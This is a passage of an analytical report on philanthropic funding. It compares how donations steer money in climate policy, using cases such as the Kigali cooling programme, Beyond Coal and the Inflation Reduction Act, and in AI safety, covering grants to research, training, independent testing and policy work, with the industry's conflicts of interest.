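Some projects combine all three kinds of money. The AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which awarded over £27 million (about $36 million) to more than 60 research projects in its first round. The institute's *The Alignment Project* lists funders including British, Canadian and Australian public bodies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Schmidt Sciences and the Tactical Opportunities Fund also contributed. The funders haven't published what each one gave, though Granted AI, a vendor's blog about grants, puts OpenAI's share at $7.5 million, or about a fifth of the total.

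Counting the project as government spending would overstate the public share. Adding it to the table would also count some money twice, because the table already includes giving by two of its donors and by the AI Security Institute. The National Science Foundation's programme is similar, because Open Philanthropy provided $5 million of the $20 million offered over two years.

The OpenAI Foundation is harder to classify, and the sums are much larger. It is a nonprofit that seeks no financial return on its grants, so its giving meets the usual definition of philanthropy. But its wealth is a large stake in OpenAI, and Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, leads its work on AI resilience. The Foundation can give more when OpenAI becomes more valuable, so it has a financial interest in a company that some of its grantees might need to criticise.

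Many foundations have money from the industries they hope to change. Good Ventures' fortune comes from Facebook, whose parent company now builds AI models. In their newer investments, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures try not to profit from companies their policy grants might affect, so they normally give their shares in private AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. The OpenAI Foundation cannot do the same without giving up most of its wealth.

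The conflict matters more for some grants than for others. A grant to prepare for epidemics is unlikely to hurt OpenAI, while a grant for independent tests of its models, or for a campaign for stricter laws, might. By 1 November 2026 the Foundation hadn't published a list of its AI resilience grants, so outsiders couldn't check how much went to work that might hurt the company. Inside Philanthropy reported in September that the Foundation had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programmes, which also include curing diseases and supporting civil society, and had paid out nearly $200 million.

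The Foundation seems best counted as a donor, but not as one independent of the AI companies. Including it doesn't change the 2025 total, because the bulletin lists no AI safety grants from it that year. Leaving it out would reduce the 2026 forecast from about $1.85 billion to $1.6 billion.

The same question will soon arise with individual donors. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, the announcement of a database of projects seeking money, predicted that billions of dollars would flow into AI safety, partly from employees of AI companies. Coefficient Giving is also preparing for a wave of new donors, though it doesn't know how much they will give or when. An engineer who sells shares in an AI company and gives the money to a research group is making a private donation, but its size depends on the company's success, and the engineer may still work there. Astralis refuses donations from the major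 AI companies and their employees. If other funders followed the same rule, they would turn away much of the new money.

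## What does a donated dollar do in climate?

A donor with $1 million for climate action could buy rooftop solar panels for perhaps fifty homes. The same sum could pay analysts and lawyers to push for a subsidy that leads thousands of households to buy panels themselves. Climate funders like to call their giving catalytic, meaning that a small sum sets off much larger ones, as the subsidy would. Esmaeili and colleagues write that philanthropy can help "unlock the trillions of dollars" that climate solutions need. Some climate grants do this, but many don't, and funders usually overestimate how much money their grants move.

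### From a grant to other people's money

Steering usually begins with work that no company can sell. A foundation might pay economists to estimate what an efficiency rule for air conditioners would cost shoppers and how much electricity it would save them. Lawyers then draft a rule that fits existing law, and campaigners try to persuade voters, companies and officials to support it. Where a law already exists, a group might sue to make the government enforce it. Donors can also pay for a first demonstration, such as a small lending scheme, so that banks can see whether borrowers repay.

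If the work succeeds, a government adopts the rule or pays the subsidy, and companies and households then spend their own money. A guaranteed electricity price makes it easier for a solar company to borrow, for example, and a minimum standard removes the least efficient machines from the shops. Climate Policy Initiative's *Global Landscape of Climate Finance Snapshot 2026* (2026) reports that early policy and financing measures are helping private investment grow. Domestic private investors now supply 60% of mitigation finance and account for about 70% of its net growth since 2019. Governments took most of those early measures, and how much donors contributed to them is a separate question.

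Some grants change a market without changing a law. Helen Mountford, who runs ClimateWorks, described one in a conversation published by the Packard Foundation. In India, a philanthropic initiative helped EESL, a state-backed energy company, combine many buyers' orders for fans that use half the usual electricity. Costs fell by up to 30% and the fans' market share tripled. Mountford didn't give the starting share, which matters because tripling from 1% is much easier than tripling from 20%.

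Every step can fail. A minister may ignore the analysis, parliament may reject the bill, and households may not want the subsidy. A donor therefore learns little from the size of the sum at the end without an estimate of how much the grant changed the odds of success.

### How to calculate leverage

Leverage is the amount of other money that a grant moves per donated dollar, compared with what would have moved anyway. For a grant that aims at a policy, the calculation is:

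**money moved = (p₁ − p₀) × (S₁ − S₀)**

Here p₁ is the probability that the government adopts the policy with the grant, and p₀ is the probability without it. S₁ is what people spend on the low-carbon product under the policy, and S₀ is what they would spend without it. The leverage is the money moved divided by the size of the grant. The subtractions account for the chance that the policy would have passed without the grant, and for any spending on the product that would have happened without the policy.

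Suppose a foundation gives $2 million to a group working for a heat pump subsidy, and the grant raises the probability of the subsidy from 30% to 35%. These numbers and the ones that follow are invented. Households would spend $3 billion on heat pumps over ten years with the subsidy and $2 billion without it. The grant therefore raises expected spending on heat pumps by 5% of $1 billion, or $50 million, which is $25 for each donated dollar.

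| How the foundation counts (invented numbers) | Money moved per donated dollar |
|---|---|
| Claims all heat pump spending after the subsidy passes | $1,500 |
| Claims only the extra spending, but takes full credit for the subsidy | $500 |
| Uses the formula | $25 |
| Also allows for opponents, who cut the gain from 5 points to 3 | $15 |
| Also allows for a 50% chance of a repeal that wipes out half of the extra spending | $11 |
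| Uses the formula, but with a gain of only 0.2 points | $1 |

The foundation could honestly report any of the first three figures if it explained what it had counted. The last row shows how much the estimate depends on the change in probability. Nobody can observe that change, because a government either adopts a policy or doesn't, and we can't see what it would have done without the foundation's money. Estimates of p₁ − p₀ come from the judgement of people close to the events, many of whom made or received the grants.

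The value of p₀ also depends on other donors. If another foundation would have paid for the same analysis, the grant may have changed only who paid.

The amount of money moved is also an imperfect measure of the good done. If a subsidy takes money from other climate programmes, the gain is smaller than the formula suggests. By contrast, a ban on a harmful refrigerant might prevent a lot of warming while hardly changing what anyone spends.

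### How much foundation money goes to steering

ClimateWorks sorts grants by topic, so its data don't directly show how much foundations spend on steering versus direct provision. The best available breakdown gives average yearly giving from 2019 to 2023, by sector and by what Esmaeili and colleagues call "enabling" strategies. The table adds up their regional figures.

| What foundations funded, 2019–2023 | Millions of dollars a year | Share |
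|---|---|---|
| Public engagement | 382 | 11% |
| Governance, diplomacy and legal work | 295 | 8% |
| Sustainable finance | 223 | 6% |
| Opposing fossil fuel supply and coal power | 188 | 5% |
| Core support for groups that work across sectors | 384 | 11% |
| Clean electricity | 385 | 11% |
| Buildings, industry and transport | 333 | 10% |
| Forests | 286 | 8% |
| Food and agriculture | 250 | 7% |
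| Carbon removal | 172 | 5% |
| Cities | 96 | 3% |
| Methane and other "super pollutants" | 85 | 2% |
| Other strategies | 415 | 12% |
| **Total** | **about 3,500** | **100%** |

The total is a little higher than the $3.3 billion a year that ClimateWorks reports elsewhere for the same period, so the shares are approximate.

The top four rows, which together received about 31% of the money, are mostly steering. They include campaigns to build public support, lawsuits, work on national climate plans and attempts to change how banks and regulators treat climate risk. Some of this money is not strictly steering, because sustainable finance includes foundations' own investments in low-carbon projects.

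The sector rows mix steering and direct provision. Clean electricity covers both changing how utilities make money and building renewable power. Transport includes the Drive Electric Campaign, a network of more than 240 organisations that promotes electric vehicles mainly through policy and markets. Forests and carbon removal, which together received 13%, probably include a lot of direct provision, such as protecting land and planting trees. The International Land and Forest Tenure Facility helps Indigenous peoples and local communities secure rights to their land. By 2022 its partners had improved those rights, or the way communities govern the land, on more than 18 million hectares. If half of the money outside the top four rows paid for steering, steering's overall share would be about two-thirds, but the half is a guess.

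Core support is even harder to assign to a sector, since the recipients decide how to use it. ClimateWorks lists unrestricted money for a transport charity under transport, so its 11% figure for core support leaves out much of the flexible funding. Nearly a third of the money for grantees in the United States and Europe was flexible. Menon and Dooley report that funders label such grants inconsistently, so the true amount is hard to measure.

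The breakdown also leaves out gifts from individuals, which make up about half or more of climate mitigation giving and which nobody has sorted in this way. Some of the largest pay directly for work such as research. In 2022 the family of the investor John Doerr announced a $1 billion gift to Stanford University for a school of sustainability. The school's research may eventually influence policy, but the gift first pays for professors and laboratories.

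It is therefore misleading to describe climate philanthropy as a whole as catalytic. Some donors do specialise in steering other funding. *ECF Annual Report 2025* (2025), for example, lists "re-directing public and private finance" among the European Climate Foundation's goals. But the leverage of the best policy grants does not apply to all climate giving.

### The Kigali cooling programme

One of the most cited examples of catalytic climate giving involves air conditioners and refrigerators. They warm the climate through the electricity they use and through hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerant gases that trap far more heat than the same weight of carbon dioxide. In October 2016, governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, agreed to phase down HFCs under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer.

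A month earlier, 18 foundations had promised $52 million to help developing countries adopt efficient cooling, according to *The Kigali Cooling Efficiency Program (K-CEP)* (Pera, 2017). Pera headed ClimateWorks, which housed the new programme. Sea Change Foundation, one of the donors, says in *Kigali Cooling Energy Efficiency Program* that developing countries had asked for support to meet an ambitious timetable, and that the donors wanted to encourage an early start. Richer governments added $27 million. Sea Change calls the result an "extraordinary return on philanthropic investment".

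That is plausible, because $52 million is tiny compared with the cost of replacing the world's refrigerants, and an earlier start prevents emissions for decades. But governments had been negotiating over HFCs since 2009, and the United States and China had agreed to cooperate on them in 2013. Some kind of deal was likely without the foundations, so their success should be judged by how much they improved its terms, which Sea Change does not estimate.

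The programme then spent its money on national policies, finance and advice. K-CEP (2018) reported that it had committed close to $30 million by the end of its first year, including direct support for 38 countries. One grant in 2019 provided seed money for a clean cooling programme at ESMAP, a World Bank energy programme. This is a clear example of steering, since a small grant set up a team inside an institution that lends billions.

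ClimateWorks reports in *Celebrating the successes of the Kigali Cooling Efficiency Program* that, by 2021, the programme's grants had reached 57 countries and supported the "proposal, adoption, or implementation" of 21 appliance standards. It expected the programme to avoid 4.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050, counted 2.4 billion of those as already locked in, and estimated the cost savings at $960 billion.

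Those figures imply that donors paid about one cent per tonne. Cutting emissions directly at $10 a tonne would avoid 5 million tonnes for the same $50 million, so the programme would have been more than 800 times as effective. Policy work can be much cheaper than direct work, but a gap this large suggests that ClimateWorks credits the programme with everything that followed. Governments also had to pass and enforce the standards, manufacturers had to redesign their products, and customers had to buy them. Some countries would have adopted standards anyway. Support for a proposed standard also counts towards the 21, even if no appliance has changed.

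In 2018, the Kigali Cooling Efficiency Program was helping to draft 27 national cooling plans, according to a case story from the UN's climate body (UNFCCC, *Kigali Cooling Efficiency Program*, 2018). Four years later, the programme reported nine published plans in SEforALL's *Chilling Prospects 2022* (2022). The rest may have taken longer, but a donor who had treated every plan in progress as a result would have counted three times as many plans as were published.

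The programme's most specific claim about leverage concerns finance. *CCC Finance Program Case Studies Executive Summary*, written under the programme's later name, Clean Cooling Collaborative, reports that $10 million in grants "influenced" over $600 million of investment, a ratio of 60 to 1. ClimateWorks also gives over $600 million for the finance mobilised by the whole programme, and dividing that by the programme's full $50 million gives 12 to 1. Counting only the finance grants gives the higher ratio, but the other grants may well have helped to attract the investment.

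Neither ratio subtracts the investment that would have happened anyway. If nine-tenths of the $600 million would have gone ahead regardless, the finance grants brought in $6 of additional investment for each dollar, which would still be a good result. The case studies are also not independent evidence. The Carbon Trust, a climate consultancy, ran the application process and supported the six grantees, then wrote the studies with the programme, according to its *Clean Cooling Collaborative finance programme review*.

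The funders did commission an outside evaluation from Itad, an evaluation consultancy. Itad's *Evaluation of the Kigali Cooling Efficiency Fund (K-CEP)* (2019) describes a two-year plan for a midterm review, regular advice to the managers and a final assessment of how the programme had achieved change, but it gives no findings. ClimateWorks doesn't mention the evaluation in its list of successes. The spending and the number of countries are well documented, but the emissions, savings and leverage figures are the programme's own estimates.

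### Closing American coal plants

The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, runs the Beyond Coal campaign to close the country's coal power stations. Bloomberg Philanthropies gave the campaign $50 million in 2011 and $30 million in 2015. Its lawyers and local organisers challenge permits and argue before state regulators that electricity customers would pay less if old plants closed. More than half of the coal plants running in 2010 have since closed, or their owners have announced that they will.

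Closed coal power stations are easy to count, but the campaign's share of the credit is much less clear, because coal was losing money for other reasons. *Can Coal Make a Comeback?* (Trevor Houser, Jason Bordoff and Peter Marsters, Columbia University, 2017) attributes 49% of the fall in American coal use to cheap natural gas, 26% to lower electricity demand than expected and 18% to the growth of renewable energy. The remaining 7% covers everything else, including environmental rules.

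The campaign may have caused more than 7% of the fall, because these causes overlap. Cheap gas made many plants unprofitable, but their owners could sometimes keep them open by asking regulators to let customers cover the losses. A lawyer's arguments at the hearing could then determine whether a plant closed that year or much later. Campaigners also pushed utilities towards wind and solar power, which the Columbia researchers count under renewables.

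The campaign's effect is therefore mostly to make plants close sooner. If a plant closes in 2015 instead of 2018, the campaign has prevented three years of its emissions, minus those from whatever replaced it. Crediting the campaign with another thirty years of the plant's emissions would exaggerate the effect about tenfold. Still, $80 million would be a low price for preventing a few years of emissions from hundreds of large plants.

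The Drive Electric Campaign raises the same difficulty. It aimed for zero-emission cars to make up an average of 15% of sales in China, the United States, Europe and India, and the market passed that level in 2022, four years early. Esmaeili and colleagues present this as a success for the campaign, but cheaper batteries and Chinese subsidies may have pushed up sales faster than its planners expected.

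### The cap-and-trade bill and its opponents

In the late 2000s, many American climate donors worked for a national limit on greenhouse gas emissions. The Waxman–Markey bill would have set a cap that fell each year and let companies buy and sell permits to emit. The House of Representatives passed it by 219 votes to 212 in June 2009, but Senate leaders gave up on it in July 2010 without holding a vote. Because the bill never became law, the money spent on it led to no investment through it.

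The grants may still have been worthwhile. A grant that raises the chance of an enormous benefit from 40% to 45% can be an excellent use of money, even though it will usually look like a failure afterwards. Donors who judged their grants only by whether laws passed would avoid making such grants.

The bill also provides rare evidence on lobbying. In *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (2019), a peer-reviewed study in *Nature Climate Change*, Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode studied how much corporate lobbying changed the bill's chances. They compared companies' share prices with a prediction market, where people bet on whether the country would adopt cap and trade. When the odds of adoption rose, shares in companies that would lose from the bill tended to fall. Meng and Rode used this pattern to estimate how much each company stood to gain or lose, then compared these estimates with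 the companies' spending on lobbying.

Meng and Rode concluded that the combined lobbying on both sides lowered the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points. Companies that expected to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively than companies that expected to gain. They estimated the expected cost to society at $60 billion, based on the damage from the extra emissions.

Dividing $60 billion by 13 gives about $4.6 billion for each percentage point. On that estimate, a donor who spent $100 million and raised the bill's chances by one point would have produced about $46 of expected benefit per dollar. This figure measures avoided climate damage rather than money moved, so it is not leverage. It does support the basic case for steering, which is that very large stakes can justify spending on small changes in probability.

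The same result also gives donors reason for caution, because opponents have large stakes and can respond. If a grant makes a bill more likely to pass, companies that would lose from it have more reason to spend against it. A donor who ignores this response will overestimate p₁. The 13-point estimate is uncertain because it depends on a model of how spending turns into political influence. Meng and Rode didn't estimate what donations to environmental groups achieved.

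Donors can respond by spending some of their money on reducing opposition, for example by funding the design of policies that compensate the industries that would lose most. Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, draws a related lesson from more recent defeats. Its report *Robust to Risk* (Ackva, Yang and colleagues, 2025) faults the climate movement for investing too little "outside the progressive bubble" and overestimating support for climate policy.

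### The Inflation Reduction Act and its partial repeal

After cap and trade failed, American climate advocates turned from limiting emissions to paying people to cut them. Foundations supported teams that modelled the effects of clean-energy subsidies, think tanks that designed them and campaigns that built support among unions and voters. In August 2022 Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which offered tax credits for wind and solar power, electric cars, home improvements and factories. Early estimates put its climate and energy spending at about $370 billion over ten years.

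Donors' part in this is difficult to separate from everyone else's. The Senate vote was 51 to 50, with the vice-president breaking the tie, so any group that persuaded one senator could say that the law would have failed without it. Ten groups making that claim might all be right, but adding up their leverage would count the $370 billion ten times. The effect of a single grant is what would have changed without it, but an estimate of what donors achieved together should count the law only once.

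A rough calculation treats all the donors as one. According to ClimateWorks' regional figures, foundations gave an average of $385 million a year from 2019 to 2023 to public engagement, governance and sustainable finance in the United States, or about $1.54 billion over four years. That total overstates the cost, because much of the money went to other goals and giving was lower in the earlier years. Dividing $370 billion by $1.54 billion gives a ratio of about 240 to 1.

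The formula requires two guesses. If the donors together raised the law's chance of passing by 10 percentage points, and half of the subsidies went to things people would have bought anyway, the donors would have moved 10% of the remaining $185 billion, or $18.5 billion. That is about $12 per donated dollar. A 20-point increase would double the estimate. The estimate leaves out the private money that the subsidies attracted.

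The law's effect on investment is just as hard to measure. *The New Architects of Climate Action* (2026), a brief from the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, links the rise in private climate finance between 2022 and 2024 to the act and to similar laws in Europe and Asia. The link depends on timing, and growth in total climate finance slowed each year over the same period. American investment might still have fallen without the act, so the global trend is weak evidence either way.

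In December 2024 Esmaeili and colleagues described what the act would do "when fully implemented" and warned that election results threatened climate progress. In July 2025 President Trump signed a budget law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, that ended much of it early. Buyers of electric cars lost their tax credit at the end of September 2025, and households lost their credits for solar panels and efficient heating at the end of the year. To qualify for credits, wind and solar developers generally had to start building by July 2026 or finish by the end of 2027. Congress kept credits for batteries, nuclear and geothermal power for longer but added restrictions on foreign suppliers.

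The repeal reduces the leverage donors can claim. If the act achieves only 40% of its expected effect (another invented figure), the estimate of $12 falls to about $5. Some purchases before the deadlines were probably not extra either, because people who had planned to buy an electric car in 2026 had a reason to buy it in 2025. But solar farms that companies built with the credits will produce electricity for decades after the repeal, and new factories may continue to make cheaper batteries. A three-year subsidy can have a lasting effect if it brings down costs, while a rule that must remain in force, such as a limit on emissions from power stations, may achieve almost nothing once it is repealed.

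Institutions can reverse their climate commitments, just as governments can repeal laws. In June 2026 the World Bank Group dropped its target that 45% of its financing have climate benefits, under pressure from the Trump administration, according to NRDC. The bank may keep lending for clean energy, but advocates who helped win the target can no longer use it to hold the bank to account.

Climate donors now have to spend money on defending existing policies as well as winning new ones. Founders Pledge reports in its *Climate Fund Impact Report 2025* (2025) that it deployed nearly $40 million across three continents, partly to stabilise groups whose funding had suddenly fallen. In the United States, it made a grant focused on the Energy Department's Loan Programs Office, which lends to energy projects, and later grants drew on analysis of the new budget law. It also gave more outside the United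 States, so that a single election would put less of its work at risk.

The formula works for these defensive grants if p₁ and p₀ are the chances that a policy survives. Saving a $10 billion programme moves as much money as creating one. But opponents can try again every year, so the cost of defending a policy for a decade is ten years of grants.

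## What does a donated dollar do in AI safety?

Donors to AI safety mostly pay for researchers' time, training courses, computing and tests of AI models. When the field was small, few besides donors and the AI companies paid for such work, so projects often could not have existed without a grant. Donors also fund efforts to change what governments and companies do. The sums are better documented than the results, because most accounts of what a grant achieved come from the funder or the recipient.

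### Research and public data

Epoch AI publishes data on AI models, the computing power used to train them and the data centres that run them. Coefficient Giving argues that there is often little commercial reason to produce such data, and AI companies have good reasons to keep their own figures secret. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists the donations of $70,000 or more that it has received since 2022. Coefficient Giving gave about $48 million of the roughly $50 million with a stated amount, starting with $1.96 million in June 2022. The latest entry, $22.7 million in October 2026, is a third of the $68 million renewal that Coefficient Giving announced this year, so it is probably the first of three yearly payments. Before that, Coefficient Giving gave Epoch about $6 million a year.

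Anyone can look up what this money bought. Coefficient Giving notes that major newspapers, the British government and the 2025 International AI Safety Report have cited Epoch's work. These citations show that people use the data, but not that a minister or a company made a different decision because of it.

The $160 million grant to Resolution, Coefficient Giving's largest ever in AI safety, pays for results that don't exist yet. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is certain and $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the group needs, so Resolution could receive the full amount without any research success. Resolution will use AI systems to help with mathematical theory about alignment, meaning how to make AI do what people intend, and will test ideas in small and medium-sized experiments. It would also count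 finding out why alignment is hard as progress.

The grant adds fewer researchers to the field than its size suggests. Resolution's listed founders include Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute, and two members of the institute's alignment team. More of that team have since joined, and others came from Timaeus, a small alignment research group. These people were already working on alignment, some of them on public salaries. The grant's net effect is the extra work they can do with more colleagues and computing, minus the work the institute can no longer do without them. The alignment team ran the institute's Alignment Project, and the institute expects not to run a similar programme in 2026. It gives no reason, so the departures may be unrelated.

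Few funders could make such a grant. The sum is nearly twice the British institute's yearly budget, although Resolution will spend it over a longer period. In July 2025, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's 2024 spending on technical alignment and oversight at only about $12 million. Coefficient Giving's own total of $168 million for that year also covers security and training. Resolution's grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. Twelve days after first speaking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for him to start an institute. A typical grant now needs the approval of one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Quick decisions are valuable if dangerous systems may arrive within a few years, but they leave less time to spot mistakes.

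### Training people

BlueDot Impact runs free online courses in AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. Its *About us* page reports 400 participants in its first AI safety course in 2022, more than 10,000 people trained by 2026, and $71 million raised in total. Dividing the money raised by the number of people trained gives about $7,000 per person, but that is a poor estimate of the cost, because BlueDot has given away $12.6 million in grants and is raising money to grow from 20 staff to 50. BlueDot names some of its alumni's employers, including Anthropic and the AI Security Institute, but does not report what share of alumni changed careers.

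MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, is smaller and more selective. Its 12-week summer 2026 programme offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 of computing, housing and office space. MATS reports that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded start-ups in the field. Coefficient Giving cites the same 80% figure as evidence that its grants succeeded.

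MATS is more cautious in its internal analysis of a 2025 survey answered by 123 alumni. It treats the results as an upper bound on what the programme achieves because engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply. In the most recent group, 94% count as working at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a leading AI company, so the categories must overlap or contain errors. Asked how the programme had helped them, 32 people named research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. The last three suggest that MATS helps people get noticed at least as much as it teaches them.

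It is hard to know what the fellows would have done without MATS. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme and MATS made about 120 offers. People who can win one of those places probably have other ways into the field. The largest track ranks applicants by score and passes about the top 600 to the final stage, so MATS could learn more by comparing applicants just above the cutoff with those just below it. The value of a placement is also debatable, because an alumnus at an AI company may make its models safer or may help the company sell them sooner.

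### Why some of the work needs outside money

An organisation that tests an AI model may find something that the developer would rather not publish. If the developer is paying for the test, it can hire a different tester next time. That puts pressure on testers, who can choose easier questions or milder wording without lying. Donations remove that pressure, but testers still need the developer to give them access. Redwood and METR, for example, could work on OpenAI's premises to investigate the Hugging Face break-in only because OpenAI let them in.

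Governments could also pay for testing, and Britain does. In the United States, Senator Budd, a Republican, asked the administration in a letter published in June to let CAISI, the government's testing centre, publish its results where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The letter followed reports that the government had told CAISI to stop publishing results on leading models. An executive order that month had also told the Treasury and two security agencies to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. Secret tests may still protect people, but outsiders can't check them, which strengthens the case for testers who are independent of both the companies and the government.

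Independence is usually a matter of degree. *Funders* shows that Epoch AI has worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Epoch and OpenAI built FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that people use to compare OpenAI's models with its rivals'. Epoch also holds AI and semiconductor shares. It says it seeks full control over what it publishes, and it discloses these ties, so readers can at least take them into account.

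The research group FAR.AI depends on a mixture of funders, and argues in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that this helps it stay independent while it works with AI companies and governments. The funders are less varied than they look. They include Coefficient Giving, a Georgetown University centre that Coefficient Giving also supports, and the AI Safety Fund, which the AI industry's Frontier Model Forum supports.

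Donors have ties to the industry as well. Jaan Tallinn, who provides most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz and Schmidt Sciences co-founder Eric Schmidt also invested. All three have had a stake in a company that their grantees study, though no AI company controls their giving.

Who pays matters even more in policy work, because a group's funders affect who will listen to it. Coefficient Giving therefore calls policy money "less fungible," meaning that one donor's dollar can't simply replace another's. A conservative think tank whose main backer is a Facebook billionaire known for giving to Democrats may struggle to persuade Republican lawmakers, however good its research. A small donor with the right background might achieve more by giving such a group $100,000 than Coefficient Giving could. For this reason,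 Coefficient Giving usually advises other donors on their own grants instead of pooling their money.

### Tests and research that others have taken up

The simplest way for AI safety donors to influence companies is to pay for tools the companies use. Coefficient Giving supported Percy Liang's group at Stanford University in creating Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and also supported LAB-Bench, which tests skills used in biology research. Before releasing a model, a developer counts how many exercises it completes and uses the score to help decide whether it needs stronger safeguards. Experts write a test once, and any company or government can then run it.

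Coefficient Giving reports that leading models are now checked with both tests before release, and that national AI safety institutes have adopted them. This is good evidence that the tests are used, and anyone can check it in the reports that companies publish with their models. It is weaker evidence that the tests affect what companies do, because Coefficient Giving doesn't name a release that a high score delayed or changed. A test also becomes less useful as models improve, because once a model completes every exercise, the test can't show how far the model's abilities exceed its limit.

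Some research has spread in the same way, with donors paying for the early stage and others taking over once the idea looked useful or profitable. Redwood's work on keeping AI systems under control now also continues at the British institute. Theorem, which develops ways to prove that AI-written code is correct, began as a nonprofit with Coefficient Giving's support and later became a start-up with private investors.

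Donors have also paid governments to fund research. Open Philanthropy gave $5 million towards a $20 million programme at the US National Science Foundation (NSF). NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered projects up to $1.5 million each. Applicants had to show how they would establish that a system was safe, and the programme excluded research that would improve safety only as a side effect of better performance. Staff of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could not take part in any proposal. According to *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the programme took a year to negotiate.

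If the NSF supplied the other $15 million, each donated dollar came with three public ones. The NSF might have spent its share on other computer science anyway, so this isn't leverage in the strict sense. In that case, the donors changed the topic of the research more than the amount. They also had to accept the NSF's view of what counts as safety. In the first round, the NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects. Only two, one at Harvard and one at UCLA with the University of Illinois, are clearly about systems that generate text or other content. Most of the others concern problems such as the safety of self-driving cars, robots and power grids. These problems are real, but many are far from the risks that led Open Philanthropy into the field.

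The Alignment Project also combines donations with public money. It began in July 2025 with a little over £15 million and later received another £12 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. These include an economics project on designing rules and incentives for AI systems, and work on a safer kind of AI by a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded.

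More than nine in ten applicants received nothing, which suggests that money, or the reviewers' time, limits this kind of research more than interest does. Still, some applicants would have done similar work anyway, and not all 740 rejected proposals were good. The British government had its own reasons to take part. Transformer quotes it as describing alignment as one of the largest barriers to AI adoption. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company contributed because alignment needs ideas from outside the leading companies. Donors were therefore joining funders who already wanted more of this research, and nobody has shown how much of the £27 million the donors attracted.

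### Laws, budgets and the critics

Donor-funded groups have helped to write AI policy. In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND, a research institute that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped to draft President Biden's executive order on AI. The order required companies to tell the government about their largest training runs. That requirement lasted little more than a year, because President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

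The clearest case in state law comes from California. Outside groups there can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to write and promote it. The advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had funded, co-sponsored SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the most powerful AI models. The bill passed both houses, but the governor vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. SB 1047 and its sponsors probably helped bring about SB 53, but Wiener might have written it anyway. The veto also led the governor to ask academic experts for advice, which also shaped the new law.

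The evidence on budgets is thinner. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, has argued that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do everything the government has asked of it. IFP estimates that a minimal version of the centre would need $26 million, close to the $27 million it says the administration requested for 2027. The request came first, so the similarity isn't evidence of influence. Coefficient Giving recently hired Caleb Watney, one of IFP's founders, to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

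The sums at stake are small next to those in climate policy. The difference between $27 million and $84 million is $57 million a year, so a campaign that raised the chance of the larger budget by one percentage point would move an expected $570,000 a year. A comparable campaign for a heat pump subsidy could move far more. If the larger budget is worth campaigning for, it's because of what the testers might discover.

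Other donor-funded groups advise people who are writing rules. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit, received more requests for expert advice in 2025 from governments and from AI companies working on their safety policies. Its fellowship took 74 people that year, and alumni of its programmes went on to organisations including Google DeepMind and the US Senate.

Critics object to this route into government, partly because lawmakers may not know who is paying for the advice they get. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Some researchers also worry that focusing on possible catastrophes takes attention away from present harms like discrimination. Others suspect that strict rules suit the largest companies, because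 small competitors can't afford to follow them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules that would favour it.

Many foundations pay for policy fellowships, and AI companies lobby the same officials with much more money. The suspicion about large companies also doesn't fit SB 1047 well, because the bill applied only to the most expensive models, and OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. The first objection is harder to dismiss. Coefficient Giving itself argues, in discussing fungibility, that it matters who pays for advice, which is a good reason for lawmakers to know who does.

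### Industry money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the 2026 midterm elections through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, one of these super PACs, wants light federal rules and supports a "national regulatory framework" that, according to NOTUS, would stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. Congress rejected two attempts to limit state AI laws in 2025. Public First supports stricter regulation. The sums and results in the table come mainly from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and the Arizona Capitol Times (2026) names two of Leading the Future's main funders.

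| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Backers include | Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei | Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president |
| Spending on the midterms | over $63 million, by its own count | at least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress | 17 | 48 |
| Winners | 10 | 41, with two races still undecided |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

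The success rates are a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. The Bores primary was a more direct contest. Bores wrote New York's AI safety law, and he lost even though the side supporting him spent almost twice as much. Other state lawmakers may conclude that writing such a law is risky. But Wiener won a seat in Congress with Public First's help, and so did Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law. Leading the Future lost a South Carolina Senate race after spending more than $4.1 million on it.

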